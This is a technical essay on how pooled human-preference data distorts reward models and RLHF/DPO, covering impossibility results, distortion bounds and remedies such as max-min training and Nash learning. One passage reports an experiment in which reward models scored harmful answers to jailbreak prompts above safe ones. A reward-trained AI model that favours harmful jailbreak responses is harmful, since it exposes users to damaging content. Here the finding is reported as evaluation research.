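A better algorithm can't recover the average from the same data. If everyone agreed that D was better than E by 0.029, D would again win 57.2% of comparisons at κ = 10. D has the higher average utility in this population and E has the higher average in the earlier one, yet their comparisons are statistically identical. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under any continuous model of how judges choose, no method can always learn the ranking by average reward without information about who made each comparison.

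Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, for any learning algorithm and any distance, there are two people whose mean reward is further than that distance from the learned reward. This holds even with unlimited comparisons and after adding whatever constant brings the learned reward closest to the mean.

We can see why with just two responses, y and z. Suppose y wins 60% of comparisons, the two people supply half each, and κ = 1. Both people may prefer y by 0.41. Alternatively, one may prefer z by 1.39, and so pick y 20% of the time, while the other prefers y by 20 and picks it practically always. The mean difference in reward is then 9.3. If the 20 were 200, the mean would be 99.3, with almost no change in the data. An algorithm has to return the same answer for all of these populations, so its error can be arbitrarily large for some of them. This no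 longer holds if utilities lie in a fixed range, because the possible loss is then finite.

When the hidden context is the criterion used to judge responses, developers can often avoid the problem by recording it. They can fit one reward to the helpfulness comparisons and another to the harmlessness comparisons, then add the two using weights they choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when the criterion is not recorded, in an early experiment with reward models built on Llama 2. They took 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

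| Comparisons used in training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model keeps most of the accuracy on helpfulness but loses much of the protection. However, in the original dataset, harmful-looking prompts mostly came with harmlessness judgements, so pooled models learned to apply the appropriate criterion to each prompt. The experimenters had to make the criterion harder to guess by using GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Pooling therefore does the most damage when the prompt gives no clue to the criterion.

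The proposed remedy predicts a distribution of utilities for each response, which is wide where the hidden judgements conflict. In the better of two versions, scoring responses by the 1st percentile of this distribution cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. This rule treats contested responses cautiously and doesn't recover the average utility.

With people as judges, a little information about identity helps. If Δ is the difference in reward for a random judge and Δ̄ its average, Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled win rate by

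$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

The ordinary fit ignores the second term, which is the curvature of the logistic function times the amount of disagreement. The paper's corrected version of DPO estimates the variance from pairs of comparisons labelled by the same person. Recovering the optimal policy exactly requires much more. If every type of user judges every pair, the policy can be learned directly, but only by discarding all pairs on which the types disagree. The paper proves that no other loss that learns the policy directly can use those pairs. Using all the data requires a separate reward model for each type.

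### Near-duplicates and the choice of alternatives

A Borda score is an average over alternatives, so it also depends on which alternatives the developer samples. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses and judges who make no mistakes. Response K has utility 10 for 60% of judges and 0 for the rest. L has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest. M has utility 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. Still, L gets the highest reward, with a Borda score of 0.60 against 0.57 for K, because 90% of judges prefer L to M and only 60% prefer K to M.

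If we add two paraphrases of L that every judge considers equivalent to it, L is compared with the weak response M less often. Its score therefore falls to 0.56 and K moves ahead with 0.58, even though no judge's opinion has changed. Language models routinely produce such near-duplicates because they tend to express a few answers in many wordings.

Even a few duplicates can have this effect. Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which two responses have average rewards of 4.5 and 5, and raising a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses their order under DPO. They also analysed a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the answers as responses and estimated rewards for each political group. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, whereas the Borda score ranked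 "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. A moderate change in how alternatives were sampled changed the Borda winner.

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Paraphrases then split the weight that one of them would have had alone. The researchers prove that adding a near-duplicate barely changes the rewards under this weighted fit if judges' preferences vary smoothly across the space. The standard fit has no such guarantee. The guarantee depends on how one measures the distance between responses, and it covers only the stability of the rewards. In the example with K, L and M, the weights would restore the original order, which ranks L first despite its lower average utility.

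### Preference cycles

Pooled comparisons can also contain a pattern that no reward reproduces. Suppose a helpfulness judge makes 60% of the comparisons among three responses and a harmlessness judge makes the other 40%, both with κ = 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum (0.6, 0.4) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.507 |
| T | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.500 |
| U | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.493 |

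T beats S in 51.4% of comparisons, U beats T in 51.4%, and S beats U in 53.6%. No reward can match all three majorities, because it would need r(T) > r(S), r(U) > r(T) and r(S) > r(U). This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and it arises even though each judge is consistent. The cause is again the flattening. Each step from S to T to U gives up 1 point of helpfulness for 2 of harmlessness, and the harmlessness judge's preference is strong enough to decide the majority. Over both steps together that preference doubles, but the judge's share of wins was already near the maximum, so it no longer outweighs the helpfulness judge's. The fitted reward must still put the three responses in some order, and it ranks them in the reverse order of the weighted sum.

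With random preferences, cycles are nearly certain once there are many responses. If three judges rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations form a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. With a very large number of judges, the chance is about 1 in 11. If three judges rank 300 responses, which can be divided into 100 separate triples, the chance that none of these triples contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

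Real judges agree with each other far more than random rankings do, so these figures overstate the problem. A cycle among poor responses also has little effect on what a trained model produces. Cycles don't count against a weighted sum of separately measured rewards, because such a sum always gives a consistent order. They matter to people who think the majority verdicts themselves should be respected.

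Halpern and colleagues describe the *maximal lottery*, which picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of picking beats it on average. In the example, it picks T 57% of the time and S and U about 22% each. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards such a lottery by having it compete against other policies, without fitting a reward.

### Unanimous judgements and restricted rewards

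An unrestricted fit at least respects unanimity. If every judge finds y better than z, then y is more likely than z to beat any given alternative, so its Borda score is higher. Real reward models are restricted because the same parameters determine the scores of all responses. In one design, developers keep a language model's internal features φ(y) fixed and learn only a vector θ, so the reward is the linear function θ·φ(y). *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a reward can violate Pareto optimality by ranking a response below one that every judge finds worse.

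Their construction uses two features and three main responses, F, G and H. Two thirds of the judges rank them F, G, H, and the other third ranks them in reverse. Each response has a near copy, shifted by a tiny amount ε. The copy that matters is H′. The first group scores responses with the vector (1, 3) and the second with (−1, 0). (The vector that Ge and colleagues print for the first group doesn't produce the ranking they need, but this one does.)

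| Response | Features | Score for the first group | Score for the second group | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.94 |
| G | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.47 |
| H | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H′ | (−ε, ε/2) | ε/2 | ε | −0.47ε |

Both groups prefer H′ to H. Evenly spaced rewards best fit the disputed comparisons among F, G and H, and θ ≈ (0.47, 0) produces them with no weight on the second feature. The first group likes H′ for its second feature, so the fitted reward ranks H′ below H. The comparison between H and H′ hardly influences the fit, because the two are so close that its loss is about log 2 whichever way the reward ranks them.

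*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on the length of θ. When judges disagree, the loss penalises large reward differences in either direction, which keeps θ short. The fit then prioritises comparisons that are frequent or whose responses have very different features. The paper shows that the failure can occur even with a single judge if the length of θ is fixed explicitly. It also treats the judges as principles, in which case the theorem means that a response can receive a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

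More flexible rewards can also fail. Hollender and Kraiczy construct failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, with bounded parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers of a fixed design. Their proofs use carefully placed responses to show that failures exist, but don't establish how often they occur in practice.

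One of three proposed repairs, from Ge and colleagues, replaces the loss with a voting procedure that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous judgement, and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. This requires many separate optimisations and assumes that a linear reward can describe every judge's ranking. The procedure has to protect unanimous judgements explicitly, because any linear rule based only on majority verdicts can violate them.

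Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss but change the data. If the feature differences between compared responses cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, a fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference, provided at least two judges differ. By symmetry, each judge's loss for a θ of given length then depends only on the angle between θ and that judge's own vector. If θ went against a direction that all judges favour, rotating it towards that direction would bring it closer to every judge's vector and lower every judge's loss. Uniform directions without equal lengths are not enough. Rescaling easily makes the lengths equal, but making the directions uniform may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

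Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as given and allow each response a small correction, or slack, on top of its linear reward. A linear program finds the smallest total slack for which the rewards respect all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them to break it, but never a unanimous one. Slack exists only for responses in the data, so only the linear reward can score new ones. A second program therefore also penalises the linear reward's mistakes.

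They tested the linear part on a dataset in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model, using 500 questions at a time. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit reversed 17.5% of the unanimous and majority preferences, and the new method reversed 1.4%. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 2.2% and 0.4%. So the failure that Ge and colleagues proved possible occurs with real judgements, though rarely in this case. These figures were measured on the same preferences used for fitting, so performance on new responses could be worse.

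Most of the improvement comes from agreeing with majorities, which is good only if the majority should decide. For D and E, agreeing with the majority means giving D the higher reward. Hollender and Kraiczy make a related point about their own repair, which doesn't guarantee agreement with majorities. With two groups of judges, such a guarantee would force the reward to switch entirely from one group's view to the other's once the second group made more than half of the judgements. A developer balancing two objectives would usually want something in between.

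## How large can the loss from a pooled reward be?

A pooled reward can rank the wrong response first, but we can't tell from the ranking how much anyone loses. The size of the loss depends on what we compare the model with. A group of judges can compare it with a model trained for that group alone, while a developer who has to serve everyone with one model can compare it only with the best shared model.

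### A bound on one group's loss

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) make the first comparison in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They divide judges into groups and define the *diversity* between two groups as the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For one pair of responses, this is the difference between the groups' chances of picking the first response. If 90% of group u and 30% of group v pick y over z, the diversity is 0.6.

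Suppose group u supplies a share p_u of the comparisons and group v supplies the rest. The pooled win rate P is the average of the groups' own rates, weighted by these shares, so

$$|P-P_u|=(1-p_u)\,|P_v-P_u|.$$

If group u supplies 10% of the comparisons, the pooled rate is 36%, which is 54 points away from the group's own 90%. The paper then assumes linear rewards θ·φ(y), with feature vectors φ(y) no longer than D. A small change in θ changes the choice probabilities only slightly, so a big difference in probabilities requires a big difference in θ. This gives a lemma about the mismatch between the pooled reward and the group's own:

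$$\|\theta_{\text{pooled}}-\theta_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-p_u)}{4D}.$$

With two groups, ε is their diversity. With more than two, ε is group u's distance from some group j minus the largest distance between j and any other group. The lemma therefore covers only groups whose views are unusually far from those of some other group. The bound could be eight times as large, because the slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4. More seriously, the proof assumes that a single Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the pooled win rates exactly. This is true for two responses but generally false for three or more, as preference cycles show.

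The main theorem turns the mismatch into a loss. The *alignment gap* of group u is the value gap of the pooled policy, measured with the group's own reward. The paper states that

$$\text{gap}_u\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-p_u)}{D^2},$$

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and 1/L is a lower limit on the probability that the policies give any response.

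The printed bound doesn't follow from the lemma. The proof shows that the gap is at least λ/(4β²L) times the square of the mismatch. Putting the lemma into that expression gives ε²(1 − p_u)²/(16D²), but the printed bound has ε(1 − p_u) without the squares. Both factors are below one, so leaving out the squares makes the printed bound too large.

A small counterexample shows that the printed bound is false. It has two responses with features 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. Half the judges rate the first response 0.005 above the second, and the other half rate it 0.005 below, so the two responses have equal pooled reward. The exact formula for the value gap gives each group a loss of about 3 millionths, but the printed bound requires at least 10 millionths. More generally, the earlier upper bound on the value gap, s²/(8β), shrinks with the square of the disagreement, so no lower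 bound proportional to the disagreement can hold.

The proof also omits a factor of β and fails to square L. With all these errors corrected, the qualitative claim still holds where the lemma applies: a group loses more if its views are more unusual and its share of the comparisons is smaller. But the corrected bound gives very little information about the size of the loss, because the least likely of all possible long texts has an extremely small probability, which makes L enormous and the bound almost zero.

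### Sharing one policy and fitting one reward

Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward. However, they measure each group's loss against that group's own best model. If two groups have different best models, any shared model falls short for at least one of them, whatever its training. The measured loss therefore combines the effect of sharing one model with the effect of fitting one reward.

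*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which all the loss comes from sharing one model. Half the users give one response a utility of 1 and another response 0, and the other half do the reverse. A separate model for each half would give everyone a utility of 1. Every shared policy gives an average of 0.5, including the one trained on a pooled reward, so pooling the reward adds no further loss.

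Both losses appear in the earlier case of responses D and E, where 60% of judges mildly prefer D and 40% strongly prefer E. Without a penalty, separate models would achieve an average utility of 0.76. The best shared model always gives E and achieves 0.58, while a model trained on the pooled reward gives D and achieves 0.36. Sharing one model therefore lowers average utility by 0.18, and fitting a single reward lowers it by another 0.22.

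If the judges are criteria, the loss from sharing one model hardly matters, because a developer who wants to balance helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't want one model that is only helpful and another that is only harmless. The loss that matters to the developer is the second one, which better training on the same objectives could remove.

### Training for the worst-off group

The method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose has two stages. It first sorts the judges into a chosen number of clusters, each with its own reward model:

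1. Assign each judge to the reward model that makes that judge's recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the judges assigned to it.
3. Repeat until the assignments settle.

Then it trains a single policy. At each step it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. The goal is to maximise the lowest group average, which is one of several fairness goals that differ from maximising a weighted sum.

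Clustering requires knowing which comparisons came from the same judge. The second stage requires the groups' rewards to be on a common scale, but the published algorithm includes no step that puts them on one. Comparisons don't determine the constant in a reward, so adding 10 to every reward of one group fits its choices equally well, yet can stop that group from counting as the worst-off.

In a small test with GPT-2, positive film reviews were preferred in 80% of the comparisons and short ones in the other 20%. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 acting as the judges. In one dataset, group A wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and group B wanted ones that only a doctoral student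 in the field could follow. The table shows how accurately the reward models predicted each group's choices and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original.

| Training | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, A:B = 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
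| Single reward, 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The reward model's accuracy for group B falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than random guessing (0.5). Most of the drop occurs between group-size ratios of 1:1 and 2:1, as expected if the larger group decides most disputed comparisons as soon as it is clearly larger.

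The win rates are much weaker evidence. They come from 50 test prompts, so each has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The pattern recurred in two other datasets. At 10:1, the minority's win rate was 46.0% with a single reward and 56.0% with max-min training in one dataset, and 45.0% and 55.6% in the other. But the clustering experiment used equal numbers of judges from each group, so the single reward at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. The max-min method beat it by between 0.8 and 8 points, and all of these gains could be noise. GPT-4 also both simulated the judges and scored the results, so the experiment measures agreement with GPT-4's simulation of each group rather than with real people.

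### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, remove the cost of sharing by comparing the trained policy with the best shared policy. All judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same comparison sharpness κ, and their utilities lie between 0 and 1, because the possible loss would otherwise have no limit. Write Ū for the average utility over all judges. The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio

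$$\frac{\max_{\pi}\bar U(\pi)}{\bar U(\pi_{\text{method}})}$$

over all populations of judges, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best shared policy. If the judges are criteria, Ū is the weighted sum whose weights are their shares of the comparisons, so the ratio also applies to a developer who chose those shares as weights.

Gölz and colleagues limit the KL divergence from the reference policy to a fixed budget instead of subtracting a penalty, and they take the maximum over policies within that budget. The two versions are closely related, because a policy that is optimal with a penalty is also optimal within a budget equal to its own divergence.

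### Why sparse comparisons force a loss

Even the best possible method has a distortion above 1 if each judge makes only one comparison. To see why, suppose κ = 10 and there are 100 responses. About 4.8% of judges give one niche response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The other 95.2% give the niche response 0 and every other response 0.01.

When the niche response is compared with any other, the passionate judges almost always pick it and the rest pick it about 47.5% of the time, so overall it wins exactly half its comparisons. The other responses also win half of theirs, because no judge distinguishes between them. The pooled data are therefore fair coin flips, and nothing in them identifies the niche response. Yet its average utility is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of each other response.

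Any method has to give some response a probability of at most 1/100, and that response could be the niche one. In that case the method achieves at most 0.0099 and its ratio is at least 4.8. More responses and a smaller utility for the majority push the ratio towards its limit,

$$d_\kappa=\frac{\kappa/4}{\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12}=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

The bound is 1.08 at κ = 1 and 5.0 at κ = 10. The numerator is how much a utility difference of 1 would raise the win probability if the logistic curve continued as a straight line from its centre, and the denominator is how much it actually raises it. The bound therefore measures how much the flattening of the curve reduces the increase in win probability.

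Several comparisons from each judge could expose the niche response, because a judge who picks it once will probably pick it again. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per judge are enough to recover the mix of types in the population. The time a judge takes to answer can also indicate how strong the preference is.

However, Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds for any method that avoids *Condorcet losers*, no matter how many comparisons each judge makes. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses a majority contest against every alternative, and a method avoids such responses if it never gives one a probability above one divided by the number of responses. Making the niche response slightly less popular turns it into a Condorcet loser, and most reasonable voting rules then reject it.

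### What RLHF and DPO can lose

With no limit on divergence, a policy trained on a pooled reward always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that this policy's distortion exceeds d_κ for every κ, and is at least about κ when κ is large. Their upper bound was d_κ squared, or 25 at κ = 10. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) reduces the upper bound to 2d_κ, which leaves only a small gap between the bounds. By the two papers' formulas, the worst-case ratio at κ = 10 is between 8.0 and 10.0. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because it fits the same reward implicitly.

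A limit on divergence can make things far worse. Consider three responses at κ = 10.

| | Share of judges | Utility of J | Utility of N | Utility of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Q is by far the best response. Of the other two, J has an average utility of 0.1 and N only 0.00045. Suppose Q makes up 99.95% of the responses that the developer samples for comparison. The scores of J and N then depend almost entirely on how they do against Q. J wins about 0.035% of these comparisons and N about 0.050%. The majority prefers J to N, but this barely affects their win rates against Q because the logistic curve is so flat at such low win rates. The tiny minority is enough to put N ahead, so N gets the higher reward.

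This would be harmless if the policy could choose Q. But suppose the reference policy gives Q negligible probability and splits the rest equally between J and N. A modest divergence budget lets the policy move freely between J and N but not to Q. The policy moves to N, where the average utility is about 220 times lower than at J. Gölz and colleagues prove that such ratios grow exponentially with κ.

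The construction depends on a mismatch between the responses that the developer compares and those that the reference policy produces. It therefore doesn't apply to developers who sample the responses they compare from the reference policy, but it may apply to those who reuse comparisons of another model's responses. Whether the exponential loss can occur without this mismatch is an open question.

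When some pairs of responses are compared far more often than others, the ratio can grow without bound, for any fixed κ and even without a limit on divergence. In one example, there are three equal groups of judges and a chain of responses. The first response has a utility of 1/3 for everyone. For each later response, the group that liked the previous one most drops to zero, and each of the other two gains slightly less than half of what that group lost. At κ = 10, the second response beats the first in 54.5% of comparisons, although average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.315. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step while average utility falls towards zero, so a longer chain gives a larger ratio.

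### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and others introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often judges would pick the first. Two policies play a game by responding to the same prompt, and the payoff is the predicted win rate. The method looks for the policy with the highest win rate against whichever opponent does best against it. In practice, a model approaches this policy through self-play against earlier versions of itself.

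Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage, and the solution wins at least half the time against every policy within the divergence limit. Without that limit, and with a fixed list of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery.

This property leads directly to a bound on distortion. The logistic curve lies below its tangent for positive differences in utility and below a chord for negative ones. Let m₀ = 1/4 be the slope of the tangent and m_κ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ the slope of the chord. For utilities between 0 and 1, averaging over judges gives

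$$P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\kappa\big[m_0\,\bar U(y)-m_\kappa\,\bar U(z)\big].$$

Now draw y from the Nash policy and z from the best shared policy π*. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is on average at least zero. Therefore

$$\frac{\bar U(\pi^*)}{\bar U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})}\;\le\;\frac{m_0}{m_\kappa}=d_\kappa.$$

This equals the lower bound, so no method that uses one comparison per judge can have a better worst case. The proof holds for every reference policy, every divergence budget and every way of sampling response pairs that gives each pair a nonzero probability.

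A pooled reward allows no such direct comparison with π*. The response it scores highest is the one that does best against the average sampled alternative, but that average may be irrelevant to the choice the policy faces. In the example with J, N and Q, Nash learning compares policies that can hardly use Q, so the outcome depends on the contest between J and N, which J wins 73% of the time.

But the data has to include that contest. If J and N each make up 0.025% of the sampled responses, only one comparison in eight million is between them. A real preference model would have to guess the result from similar responses, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it would do so. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also objects that preparing for a worst-case opponent makes Nash learning more pessimistic than training on a reward, which may not suit a language model that faces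 no such opponent.

### From the worst case to ordinary data

Gölz and colleagues suggest that a plausible value for κ is about 4.6, which means a judge picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. At that value, Nash learning has a distortion of 2.34, and a pooled reward without a divergence limit has a distortion between 3.1 and 4.7. These figures are guarantees against the least favourable population and don't predict the loss in a typical one.

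A large ratio can also come with a small loss. In the example with the niche response, the ratio is about 5, but the average judge loses only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With D and E, the ratio is only 1.6, but the loss is 0.22. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If every response had an average utility of at least 0.5, no method could have a ratio above 2.

A method with a better worst case can still do worse on some datasets. When D and E are the only options, Nash learning makes the same mistake as the pooled reward and chooses D, because D wins 57% of the comparisons. Suppose a third response, V, has a utility of 0 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. E beats V 97% of the time, while D beats V only 60% of the time. If the developer samples all three equally often, E gets the highest Borda score, so the pooled reward correctly ranks it first. Nash learning still chooses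 D, because D wins a majority against both alternatives.

Brodkey and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how much the judges disagree. If a policy wins at least half the time against every allowed alternative, as the Nash policy does, it falls short of the best shared policy by at most d_κ − 1 times the average utility that judges would gain if each received a personal favourite instead. The loss from working from comparisons is therefore small when judges lose little by sharing a policy. At κ = 10, if personal favourites would add 0.02, the Nash policy loses at most 0.08. If nearly everyone has the same favourite and the divergence budget allows that favourite, the loss is close to zero.

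They use this to serve known groups of users, such as those with particular account settings. Their method uses a single comparison per user to learn one policy that takes a user's groups into account. The policy matches the d_κ guarantee for every group at once, relative to the best fixed policy for that group. Training a separate model for each group wouldn't work because groups may overlap, and a user in two groups can receive only one of the models. The number of comparisons required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users.

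In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which treats everyone alike. Part of that difference comes from sharing one policy across groups, because the benchmark is again each group's own best policy. Both ratios are modest, but a choice among four coffees leaves far less room for extreme cases than open-ended text does.

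## Which trade-offs can no weighted sum reach, and what can reach them?

A developer who records the criterion behind each judgement can avoid the losses from pooling by fitting one reward per objective and training on a weighted sum. For some kinds of problem, some good trade-offs stay out of reach whatever weights the developer picks, but a language model can avoid most of this difficulty by randomising its answers. Vamplew and colleagues raised the objection about scalar rewards in general, and *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) raises it about language models.

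### A compromise that no weighting selects

Keep the three responses from the running example and change their scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum, with weight a on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | a |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − a |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Either a or 1 − a is at least 0.5, so C never scores highest. Adding the KL penalty doesn't help. If the reference policy is uniform, C's probability stays below its initial one third for every weighting and every penalty strength β, even though C is the only response that does moderately well on both objectives.

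A coin toss between A and B averages 0.5 on both, which beats C on both. If only averages matter, weighted sums are right to pass over C. (With the original scores, the coin toss averaged 0 and C scored 0.5, so C was the better compromise.)

But nobody receives the average. Under the coin toss, half the users get an answer with a harmlessness of 0 and the other half get a useless refusal. Someone who wants every answer to be balanced will prefer C. The two goals differ in whether one takes the worst objective after averaging or before:

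| Policy | Worst of the two averages | Average of each response's worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The goal in the last column is a single reward, R(y) = min(r₁(y), r₂(y)), because it gives each response one number and averages those numbers, but it isn't a weighted sum. Training on it at β = 0.1 gives C 96% of the time. So a single reward can balance the objectives within individual answers, provided the developer combines each response's scores before averaging across responses.

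*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same concern more generally. It defines Pareto optimality for the whole distribution of outcomes instead of its average, which matters in applications such as autonomous driving.

### Why weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal average

For averages, a short proof shows that weighted sums miss nothing if the model can be any distribution over responses. Give each objective its own penalised value,

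$$J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Now mix two policies by using π with probability λ and π′ otherwise. The average reward of the mixture is exactly the mixture of the average rewards. The KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence is at most the mixture of the two divergences. Hence

$$J_i(\lambda\pi+(1-\lambda)\pi')\;\ge\;\lambda J_i(\pi)+(1-\lambda)J_i(\pi'),$$

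which means that each J_i is concave.

Let G be the set of all lists of values (v₁, …, v_m) that some policy matches or exceeds on every objective. The inequality makes G convex, because a mixture of two policies matches or exceeds the same mixture of their values. Suppose π* is Pareto optimal for the penalised values. Then no point of G is higher than π* on every objective. The separating hyperplane theorem therefore gives weights w, not all zero, such that

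$$\sum_i w_i v_i\;\le\;\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi^*)\qquad\text{for every } v \text{ in } G.$$

None of these weights can be negative, because G contains points with arbitrarily low values on any objective, and a negative weight would make the left-hand side arbitrarily large at those points. If we rescale the weights to add up to one, the sum of the w_iJ_i(π) is J_w(π), the usual penalised objective for the weighting w, so π* maximises it. J_w has only one maximiser, π_w, so π* = π_w.

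Conversely, every π_w is Pareto optimal, again because the maximum is unique. So when β > 0, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that are optimal for some weighting.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result, without a penalty, for agents that act over many steps. They show that the set of achievable values is convex if the agent may randomise its actions, so every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some weighting. For more than a decade, researchers had believed the set was irregular in shape and had blamed weighted sums for missing parts of it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, add that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, for tasks of fixed length, so the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum with all weights positive.

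### Where gaps can still appear

The proof requires that solutions can be mixed. Das and Dennis gave the classic warning about weighted sums in 1997, but they were considering optimisation problems in general, where mixing two solutions is often impossible. A language model can't mix answers either if it always outputs its most likely one. For one prompt, C is then Pareto optimal and no weighting selects it. The gap shrinks over many prompts, because a model that gives answers like A to half of them and answers like B to the rest averages 0.5 on both objectives without any randomness.

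A network with a fixed number of parameters can also leave some trade-offs out of reach, because it may be able to represent two policies but not their mixture. The developer can restore the mixture by picking one of the two models at random for each conversation, but this requires storing both.

Agnihotri and colleagues support their claim about missing trade-offs with a toy problem. Inputs x and outputs y are numbers between 0 and 1, and the policy gives one output for each input. They use two pairs of rewards:

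- In the first pair, r₁ = eˣ + √y − y and r₂ = −sin x − y². The first reward is highest at y = 1/4 and the second at y = 0, so the good trade-offs lie between these outputs. Both rewards are concave in y, and every one of these trade-offs maximises some weighted sum.
- In the second pair, r₁ = (x + y)² and r₂ = log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). Every weighted sum is convex in y and therefore picks 0 or 1, missing all the outputs in between. But randomising between 0 and 1 gives higher averages than any output in between, just as the coin toss beats C.

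Even in the second case, averaging over inputs removes the gap. The best policy for a weighted sum outputs 1 when x is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, and the threshold moves smoothly as the weights change. In the experiment, a policy trained on a weighted sum missed large parts of the front. Each weighting gives only one trade-off, so tracing the front requires training with many weightings.

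### When the weights are hard to control

Even if every trade-off is optimal under some weighting, we may not be able to choose one by setting the weights. Without a penalty, equal weights in the example give A, B and every mixture of the two a score of 0.5, so the coin toss is optimal, but so is always giving A. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.501 makes always giving A the only optimum.

Lu and colleagues identify this instability as a main reason methods based on weighted sums do badly in practice. To fix it, they add a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy's choices. Each weighting then has one optimal set of values, which changes continuously with the weights. In four simulated robot tasks, their method learned faster than the alternatives and varied less between runs. In the one task where they tested different strengths of the term, making it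 too strong lowered the final performance.

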